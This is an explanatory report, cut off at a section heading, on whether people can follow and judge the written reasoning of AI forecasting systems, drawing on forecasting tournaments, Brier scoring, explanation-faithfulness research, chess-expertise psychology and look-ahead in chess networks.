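# Can people follow the reasoning of AI forecasters, and can they tell better reasoning from merely strange reasoning?

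## The question, and what "legible", "superhuman" and "alien" mean

An AI forecaster is a system, usually a language model with search tools and a fixed procedure around it, that gives probabilities for future events, such as whether a bill will pass or two countries will go to war. Researchers grade these systems the way they grade people, by comparing the probabilities with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pioneered tournaments of this kind, which identified a small number of people, called superforecasters, whose forecasts were consistently among the most accurate. In the tournaments of 2026, the best AI forecasters have become about as accurate as the best people. Most of these systems also give a rationale, meaning the written reasons for a probability, and so far a patient reader can usually follow it.

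Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, doubts that this will last. In a mid-2026 interview, reproduced as an edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said he expects readers to start seeing "five paragraphs of dense reasoning and then a surprising conclusion" within about a year. He expects that the conclusion won't really make sense to the reader but will turn out to be very accurate. He granted that he can't prove this, and said that human superforecasters tend to disagree with him because they think their own methods are already close to the best possible and that machines will add little.

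By his own account, current systems give his prediction little support. He finds them "quite human" in how they structure their reasoning. Like human forecasters, they look at what happened the last ten times something similar came up, as one would expect given how much human reasoning they learned from. The one exception he mentioned was Anthropic's model Claude Fable, whose explanations struck him as "a little alien" because they used short sentences full of jargon, each with more information than people usually fit into one. But this describes how the model writes, and a compressed sentence can express an ordinary thought. A reader can also ask for a longer explanation.

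### One forecast, from question to probability

The blogger Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know its chances. Forecasters need a precise question, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of the model, each with its own piece of the research), read 16 websites, and begun looking into whether a standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7%, with 212 sources.

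The rationale described several requirements that must all be met. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work has not produced a vaccine. The project's own timetable leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use before 2040. People may not bother with a regular nasal spray to avoid a mild illness, and refitting buildings to clean the air costs a lot. The United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to show.

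Anyone can follow that reasoning. Four independent hurdles with even odds at each would leave a chance of about 6%, so a low number is expected. But the rationale, as Alexander quotes it, gives no probability for any of the four hurdles, so a reader can see why the chance is low but can't work out why it is 7% rather than 4% or 12%. Alexander then put the question to a rival system, Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who said 5 to 10% depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show that any of the three forecasts is right, and the answer may not be known until 2040.

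FutureSearch keeps much of its procedure private. Its *Forecasting Polymarket Questions with AI* mentions six research agents per question, and its documentation, *Forecast*, describes a later pass that reconciles each answer with what the system has learned from thousands of other forecasts. (A related idea is the consistency check, which tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. For example, an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2035 than by 2040.) The hedge fund Bridgewater has been more open about its system, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe step by step in *AIA Forecaster*.

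The system starts with several agents that work independently. Each one searches the news, chooses each new query based on what the last one found, and writes a draft containing some reasoning and a probability. The system needs several drafts because single runs are unstable. One run misses a key article, another uses the wrong base rate (how often such things have happened before), and occasionally one reaches an odd conclusion by chance. The plain average of the drafts is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the drafts, weigh them and give its own probability, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave the outliers too much weight. Giving a supervisor agent a narrower job worked. It finds the points on which the drafts disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and then gives a probability.

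The last step is to adjust the forecast with a formula called Platt scaling. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. They may give 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%, for example. The formula corrects for this by moving forecasts toward 0% or 100%. If it squared the odds, a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) would become 69% (9 to 4), and one of 10% would become about 1%.

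Other systems divide the work differently. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a planner that splits the question into a few analytical angles before any searching starts and gives each angle its own solver. For the common cold, the angles might be virology, money, public habits and measurement. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which one step gathers all the information and another sets the probability from those notes, without internet access. Most good systems combine drafts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, 86% of the winning bots in the site's autumn 2025 tournament did this, and winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the other bots.

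Someone reading the reasons behind a forecast from a system like Bridgewater's may find that no draft argued for the final number. That number depends partly on the drafts, partly on how the supervisor settled their disagreements, and partly on a formula whose only justification is that these models have been too cautious in the past.

### How a forecast earns its score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 7% forecast has two possible scores.

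Colds do not fall by half: (0.07 − 0)² = 0.0049
Colds do fall by half: (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Preseen's 8.8% forecast would score 0.0077 if the event didn't happen and 0.8317 if it did, so one outcome could barely separate the two systems. Telling good forecasters apart takes many questions.

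A little algebra shows what the score rewards. Suppose that, on the information available, the event has a chance q, and the forecaster says p. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Forecasters get the best expected score by being honest, since the expression is smallest when p equals q. The last term, q(1 − q), stays the same whatever the forecaster does. Schwarz and the superforecasters therefore disagree about how much of the error in the best human scores a better forecaster could remove. Schwarz thinks the world holds many patterns that people have never noticed. By contrast, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human performance there is already near the limit set by chance.

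Reasons appear nowhere in the formula. A forecaster with a baffling rationale, or none, can earn an excellent score.

### Followed, true, or merely convincing

When someone says that a rationale "makes sense", they may mean that it is legible, faithful or persuasive. An explanation is legible if a competent reader can follow it and check it step by step. It is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls persuasiveness "plausibility" and separates it from faithfulness, since an explanation can have either one without the other.

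*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of text that is easy to follow but has no effect on the answer. A language model working on a geometry problem wrote a reasoning trace, the text such models write for themselves before they answer. At one point it wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The researchers cut the trace off after each step, had the model finish it many times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The general remark about checking did not change that rate. The remark about point A, which exposed a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks look equally important on the page. The general remark is perfectly legible, but it did not cause the answer and would hardly persuade anyone.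 When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed.

A faithful account can be just as useless to a reader. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses experiments on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The classifiers respond quite consistently to image features that people can't see. A full list of those features for one picture would give the real cause of its label, but nobody could follow the list or find it convincing.

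Persuasion needs neither of the other two. A report full of technical terms and citations can persuade someone who has not followed any of it, even if nothing in it affected the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that in reasoning traces, text that looks like systematic deliberation raises trust without justifying it. The worst case is probably an explanation that is readable and convincing but misstates how the answer was reached. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* imagines a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

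Legibility is the easiest of these to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow them. Five models from that year each averaged above 97% of the maximum on hard problems they had answered correctly. Reasoning can get a high grade without being right or even relevant to the answer. There is no direct measure of faithfulness, so researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary from task to task and from model to model. Alexander's cold forecast is legible, and most people would find it persuasive, but nothing in it shows whether those four reasons produced the 7%.

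It would be unfair to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Schwarz pointed out that human superforecasters cannot fully explain their reasoning either, and compared them to a chess grandmaster who just sees the right move. In this report, "recognition" means reaching an answer at once because the situation matches stored patterns, without working it out.

### Better and stranger are separate matters

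If an AI's analysis of a political strategy looked unlike anything a person would produce, this might be a sign that AI was starting to surpass us, as Schwarz suggested, or equally that the system was confused. "Superhuman" means more accurate or stronger than the best people on a stated task, as shown by results. "Alien" means using patterns or steps that people do not use or recognise, whether the result is right or wrong. Some systems are both, some are only one, and some are neither.

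| | Familiar | Alien |
|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman** | A pocket calculator doing arithmetic | A chess endgame database, which plays perfectly through sequences that no expert can explain |
| **Not superhuman** | The common-cold forecast: a number within the human superforecaster's range, for reasons a person would give | An image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle |

Forecasting results determine whether reasoning is superhuman (the row), and a comparison with human methods determines whether it is alien (the column). Finding a rationale bizarre is evidence only about whether it is alien.

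Which column an AI forecaster belongs in also depends on whether we look at its behavior or its internal workings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Today's AI forecasters are outwardly familiar, at least in their rationales, but the calculation inside the model may be nothing like what goes on in a person.

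The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more broadly to placing AI on a single scale from below human to above human. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to reach goals, across many kinds of goals and environments. A single scale would need a weight for each kind, and no set of weights is better justified than the others. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 at arithmetic and 3 at making sense of a cluttered room, while a person scores 4 and 8. The machine wins 6.6 to 5.6 if arithmetic gets 60% of the weight, but the person wins 6.4 to 5.4 if it gets 40%.

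They therefore expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, so that it does brilliantly at one thing and then makes a mistake few people would make. If so, one silly mistake does not show that a system is weak in general, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people are stupid. A superb result on one task is also not a reason to trust the system on another.

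Forecasters can still be ranked on a single task with a fixed score, such as the Brier score on a given set of questions. But forecasting is itself a mixture of tasks. Alexander's best guess in mid-2026 was that bots were very slightly better than the top human forecasters on finance and very slightly worse on everything else. If he was right, bots would have done better against people in a tournament with more questions about share prices. One of the best forecasters Schwarz has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch on ordinary near-term questions, but to have a huge edge in a world transformed by AI, where the past is a poor guide. Schwarz disagrees, though he admits that the claim is hard to test.

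### Within our grasp or beyond it

Could people come to understand a system that is both superhuman at forecasting and alien? David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, has described two possibilities. One is that people can still grasp superior reasoning once someone has shown it to them. For example, a person can go through the games of AlphaZero, a program far stronger at chess than any human, and mostly understand its moves. The other is that ability keeps rising to levels that no human can understand, however good the teacher.

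An endgame database may give a forced win in fifty moves, and the only reason for any one of those moves is that a computer has checked every alternative. There may be no shorter explanation, which seems to support the bleaker view. Manheim replies that this is exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence, and that such search becomes hopeless as the number of possible actions grows. That seems right for forecasting, where nobody can list all the ways an election might go. If AI forecasters do surpass us, they will more likely do so through something like a trained intuition, and it is much less clear whether people can learn it.

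People may be able to learn ideas that baffle them now. An educated person of the sixteenth century could not have understood a nuclear reactor from a day's visit, but might well have understood it after some years of study with good textbooks. Schwarz allows for something similar. A system might find a hidden regularity in international politics that it cannot put into words, yet still write a program that captures the rule, which people could read and find sensible. Such an idea would be teachable, meaning that people can learn it and then use it successfully without the machine. If they did so, that would show the idea is teachable, but failure would be weaker evidence that it isn't, since the lesson might be at fault.

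## Chess grandmasters: seeing the move before the reasons

Schwarz compares forecasters to chess grandmasters and says in The Transcript Desk that the move "just popped into their head". Psychologists have studied grandmasters since the 1930s, so this description can be checked, and it covers about half of what happens.

### Ten players, one position

Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. De Groot (1978) recalls in *Thought and Choice in Chess* that he expected the masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper. They chose better moves but did not calculate deeper. For one position, he compared five grandmasters with five experts, strong players below master level.

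| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Greatest depth, counting each side's moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the five experts did. Yet de Groot concluded that a reader could not generally tell a grandmaster's transcript from an expert's by its structure. The players differed in which moves they examined. The grandmasters saw almost at once what was important in the position and spent their time on the relevant lines.

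The players who found the win and the players who missed it considered nearly the same number of alternatives and analysed them to nearly the same depth. This suggests that how thorough a rationale looks is a poor guide to a forecaster's skill. The grandmasters also differed a lot in how much they could put into words. Euwe reasoned in an orderly way from the features of the position to a plan and then to a move. Paul Keres said very little and concluded flatly that White would win. Salo Flohr had trouble thinking aloud at all. All three were among the best players in the world, so a short or awkward account did not indicate weak play.

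*Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that critics have objected to de Groot's small sample of ten players, his statistics and his choice of participants. The position he used may also have been too easy to reveal differences in calculation. When Campitelli and Gobet gave players very complex positions, the stronger ones searched deeper and faster, and considered more possibilities. Masters can evidently calculate more than weaker players, but they didn't need to in de Groot's position.

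### Five seconds at the board

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds, removed the pieces, and asked them to set it up again from memory. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) gives the scores for one position with 22 pieces. Euwe placed all 22 correctly, de Groot himself 21, an expert 16 and an average player 9.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether great players simply have better memories, using a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. Some positions came from games between advanced players, and others had the same pieces placed at random. On real middle-game positions, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. On the random boards the master's advantage disappeared, and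 all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped on both kinds of board, so it doesn't explain the master's advantage on real positions.

Chase and Simon explained the result with "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player stores and recalls as single items. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A beginner needs one item for nearly every piece, while a master may store a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one item. To find where chunks began and ended, Chase and Simon timed the players as they placed the pieces. The players worked in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces placed in the same burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a color. Pieces placed on either side of a pause were related in these ways little more often than by chance.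 More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three common types: pawn chains, castled-king positions and clusters of pieces of one color.

The master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. This did not fit the idea that everyone has room for the same number of chunks, which implies that the master's chunks should be bigger but not more numerous. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organize chunks into larger structures, or might fill gaps by making good guesses about where pieces usually stand. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, found that masters used much larger chunks than the 1973 master had, and added large stored patterns called templates to the theory.

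Later work has also revised the finding on random boards. Chase and Simon had one master and a handful of random positions, too few to reveal a small advantage. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled the studies done since and found that experts do keep some advantage on random material. This correction supports the idea of chunks. Randomly placed pieces still form a few small familiar groups by accident, such as two pawns side by side, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. If masters took in the board only as a meaningful whole, they would have no advantage on random boards.

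### Intuition as recognition

The theory has to explain how players find good moves as well as how they remember positions. It proposes that a familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that usually work when it appears. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes some evidence for this from experiments by Bilalić and colleagues. Players who specialized in particular openings remembered positions and solved problems better when the positions came from those openings. The gap was large enough that a grandmaster in unfamiliar openings would play only like a master. If skill came mainly from general calculating power, it should not depend so much on the opening.

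Herbert Simon, who ran the 1973 experiment with William Chase, later wrote, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Kahneman and Klein endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and cite an estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. On this view, a grandmaster sees the right move the way a small child tells a dog from a cat. The child relies on real features of the animal but can't list them.

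So we can infer little about whether a judgement is good from the lack of an explanation, and an explanation may be found later. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first describe how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and listed the signs they had been using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a training program for new nurses around the list.

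### What calculation adds

If strong chess players choose moves mainly by recognizing patterns, then having less time to think should hurt their play only a little. Tight time limits hurt expert play surprisingly little both in speed chess (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) and when a champion played several strong opponents at once (Gobet and Simon, 1996).

But it did suffer, and other work suggests that the extra time matters. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud over tactical problems, and used a chess program to grade their initial and final choices of move. Experts and weaker players alike ended up with better moves than they began with, on both easy and hard problems. Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid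 games than in slow ones.

These findings are compatible, because an expert's first idea can be better than an amateur's last one and still leave room for improvement. De Groot's grandmasters spent almost ten minutes on a single move. A grandmaster's first idea is a candidate, which the grandmaster then checks by working out how the opponent might reply. The checking is much easier to put into words ("if I take the pawn, the knight is lost") than the first idea, and another player can go over it on a board. Kahneman and Klein say that weaker players could see that an idea of Bobby Fischer's or Garry Kasparov's was right once someone led them through it, though they could not have found it themselves.

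### When to trust an intuition nobody can explain

Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that people can develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have had enough practice in it, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

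They recommend looking at these conditions because the person's confidence is a poor guide. People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. Confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, even when it is flimsy. A well-written rationale can mislead its reader in much the same way.

Chess easily meets both conditions. The rules never change, and a weak king position is as dangerous today as it was last year. A player who overlooks a fork loses a piece a move later, and serious players get this kind of feedback thousands of times. A move that looks right to a grandmaster therefore deserves some trust even when they can't say why, though less in an opening they never play.

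Political questions that will be answered within a month, such as whether a parliament will pass a particular budget by the end of next month, have some regularities. Governments with a majority usually pass their budgets, deadlines push people to decide, and party leaders tend to count their supporters before scheduling a vote. The existence of superforecasters is also evidence of regularity, since nobody could stay ahead for long if the outcomes were pure chance. Feedback arrives within weeks, and it is clear if the question was precise. But a forecaster learns much less from each answer than a chess player learns from losing a knight, because a 70% forecast can fail even if the forecaster made no mistake. If someone says 70% when the right figure is 60%, about 60 events will happen over 100 such questions instead of 70, and luck alone typically moves the count by about 5. It therefore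 takes roughly a hundred forecasts before the error begins to stand out. Someone who has made and scored several hundred forecasts has earned some trust in an unexplained hunch, unlike a commentator who has never kept score.

Alexander's question about the common cold in 2040 meets neither condition. A few regularities help, such as the usual time from laboratory to approved vaccine, but the outcome also depends on inventions, budgets and epidemics that have not happened yet. Kahneman and Klein even describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity environment", where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. Practice doesn't help either, because someone who makes a fifteen-year forecast at 30 won't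 learn the result until 45. An unexplained hunch about 2040 therefore deserves almost no weight, whoever has it. Any trust in the 7% forecast has to come from the reasons given for it, which a reader can at least check.

Developers can test an AI forecaster on thousands of past questions whose answers they already know, which gives them more feedback in a week than a person gets in years. They can't yet test it this way on questions about the world in 2040, because the answers aren't known.

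Machines can also beat people without any deep insight. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Formulas did well where the cues were weak, largely because they used the cues in the same way every time. In a study by Goldberg (1970), 29 clinicians judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own judgements, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formula had no extra information, but it was more consistent. Many of the cues for forecasting politics a month ahead are weak, so an AI forecaster might become superhuman there through consistency alone, with reasoning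 that every reader would find familiar.

### A network that plays at a glance

Most chess programs search, playing out huge numbers of possible continuations before they move, whereas a grandmaster can see a move at first glance. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a program can play without search.

The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of the program about 24 years. The researchers then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. Their largest version had 270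 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a modern language model has. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating, without playing out the opponent's replies.

The model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. It couldn't have done this by looking up answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Chase and Simon had described chess skill as slow, conscious reasoning that practice turns into fast perception. Training similarly turned Stockfish's search into something like fast perception in the model.

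The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, lower than its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings earned against people and against programs are hard to compare, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all led to a certain win, it rated them about equally. Unlike a grandmaster, who would remember the plan, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

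Calculation adds a lot to a program's strength, as it does to a person's. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with search. In their tournament, Leela's move-choosing network had a rating of 2292 on its own, and Leela had a rating of 2858 with a modest amount of search. By the usual rating formula, a player with that 566-point advantage would be expected to score about 96% of the points.

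Leela's developers have since built stronger networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that correctly identified a fortress (a set-up that the stronger side can't break into) and found the only move that saved the game. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another, BT4, won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100, again without search.

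### Look-ahead inside a single pass

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of an earlier Leela network and presents evidence that it looks ahead rather than relying on recognition alone.

The network processes a position through 15 layers of calculation, keeping a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If the network merely recognized a promising knight move, the numbers it kept for h4 should hardly affect its choice of that move.

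To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They ran the network on the altered position, copied its numbers for a single square, and pasted them into a run on the original position. If the choice of move changed, those numbers must have contained something the network needed. Replacing the numbers for the square where the *third* move would land had a large effect. In one of the middle layers, it cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13% on average. Doing the same for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered, lowered the probability only to about 37%.

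The researchers found part of the route this information takes. A single number inside the network, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, controls how much information flows from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. They also trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the third move's landing square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random parameters, so the information had to come from what Leela had learned.

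This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but it doesn't show how often. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because those were likely to need look-ahead. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions.

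However, look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the network favors the right move partway through its layers and then switches to another. The paper repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to see whether the look-ahead has broken down, and argues that it still works but that general preferences learned in training override it.

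### How far the likeness goes

Expert intuition is much like the network's choice of move without search. Both come from very long practice with reliable feedback, both produce a strong move without a stated reason, and both improve with explicit calculation.

Recognition theory explains the grandmaster's first idea by stored patterns, but Leela's network does more than match patterns. It also works out some consequences, in steps that don't appear in its output, so a machine's answer may have reasoning behind it even when it arrives all at once. Grandmasters may do this too without noticing. The recall experiments can't rule it out, because they measure what players remember of a position, not how they choose a move.

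Unlike a network without search, which only outputs a rating, grandmasters can also stop, doubt their first idea and work through the replies in words that other players can check. But researchers can change one number inside a network and see what happens, which nobody can do to a grandmaster. They have even extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In that respect the machine's intuition is easier to investigate than a human's, though Jenner and colleagues still can't say exactly how the look-ahead works.

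They also caution that their results don't carry over directly to language models, and looking ahead may help more in chess than in most tasks. An AI forecaster differs from these networks because it writes out pages of reasoning before it answers, but it shares their last step, from everything it has read to a particular number. In chess, anyone can check that kind of step in a second by running Stockfish. There is no equivalent for a forecast of 7%, so readers can check only the written reasons and, eventually, the outcome.

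## Human superforecasters: how much of their judgement reaches the page

We need to know how much of their thinking the best human forecasters write down, and how much a reader can learn from it, before we can claim that AI forecasters are becoming harder to follow.

The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for questions about world politics and economics, and could add a rationale to each forecast. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, identified its superforecasters during the tournament, which it won.

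### What forecasters wrote

Forecasters often wrote almost nothing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 424,764 rationales from the winning team. Ten short phrases account for about 175,000 of them. Forecasters could pick one of these phrases, "Affirming prior forecast", from a menu, and it appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

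On 20 December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster reasoned that hardly any time was left and that the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, which Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to do. Anyone can follow this reasoning, but it would support 1% or 5% just as well. FutureSearch's rationale for the common cold, even with 212 sources, also didn't explain why the forecast was that exact number rather than a nearby one.

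About 77% of the rationales named something that would cause or prevent the event, but only 19% used past cases or statistics. Fewer than 1% broke the question into parts, estimated each part and combined the estimates.

Superforecasters wrote more than other people. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, counted an average of 60 to 83 words per rationale for superforecasters, depending on the year, and 24 to 36 for untrained people working alone. Some of the difference is probably because superforecasters worked in teams and had to justify their forecasts to each other. But even 83 words is a short paragraph, and today's AI forecasters write much longer explanations.

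### Scoring rationales for sixty patterns

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the quality of a rationale predicts the accuracy of the forecast. They first described sixty patterns of reasoning in plain language and predicted, for nearly all of them, whether the pattern would be associated with higher or lower accuracy. For example, they expected higher accuracy with "Statistical Reasoning" (using past occurrences or data to inform the forecast) and lower accuracy with "Simplification Bias" (reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view).

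They then gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, each rationale along with the question, the date and the forecaster's probability. The model scored every pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts on the same question. This keeps people from looking skilled just because they chose easy questions. The researchers then combined the pattern scores into one overall score using LASSO, a statistical method that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weight to zero for patterns that add little. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every rationale had a score, so no rationale's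 own outcome influenced its score.

The overall score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) When the researchers averaged over a whole season for each person who had written at least ten rationales, the correlation rose to .51. For older methods, which mostly count types of words, the correlations were .06 and .39.

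GPT-4o might have learned from its training data how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, and given higher scores to rationales that favoured the correct outcome. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to forecasts from a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were .16 and .46, so prior exposure to the outcomes can't explain much of the result.

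### Why 4% is less damning than it looks

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The pattern scores account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts and about 26% of the variation between forecasters. Most of the variation between single forecasts may be luck, so the 4% figure doesn't imply that 96% of a forecaster's reasoning stays hidden.

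Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the crowd says 30%. A careful forecaster says 20% and a careless one says 40%. Their Brier scores compare with the crowd's as follows, where a positive number means the forecaster did better.

| | Careful (20%) | Careless (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Event happens | −0.15 | +0.13 |
| Average over many such questions | +0.01 | −0.03 |

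One time in five, the careless forecaster wins easily. The two averages are each 0.02 from their midpoint, while luck typically moves a single result by 0.08. Now imagine a perfect reader, who can always tell from the rationale which forecaster is careful. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, the share of the variation that this reader could account for is

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.08²) ≈ 6%.

When each forecaster answers fifty such questions, luck mostly averages out and the share rises to about 76%. The real tournament was messier, and nobody knows its exact ceiling, but rationales could reveal a lot and still produce a figure of 4% for single forecasts.

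A better test is to compare the text with another predictor, the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. For single forecasts, the pattern scores did slightly better than past accuracy (.16 against .13, in a smaller sample). For a forecaster's results over a whole season, past accuracy was clearly better, with a correlation of .70 against .55, which means it explained 49% of the variation against 30%.

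So good forecasters have some advantage that lasts from year to year and isn't captured by the pattern scores. It may be partly recognition, as in chess, but some of it is probably just diligence. The season-long accuracy measure rewards updating a forecast as news comes in, and a first rationale can't show whether someone will do that. People who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate, with a correlation (.57) about as strong as that of the pattern scores. The sixty patterns are also a crude summary of a text, and a better summary might capture more of the information in it.

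The 26% figure also doesn't mean that a quarter of the reasoning reached the page. Karvetski and colleagues point out that people may leave out reasons that are hard to put into words, or add reasons they thought of only after choosing a number. A justification that a careful person invents afterwards may still look careful, and would then help to predict accuracy.

### Better at finding the worst than the best

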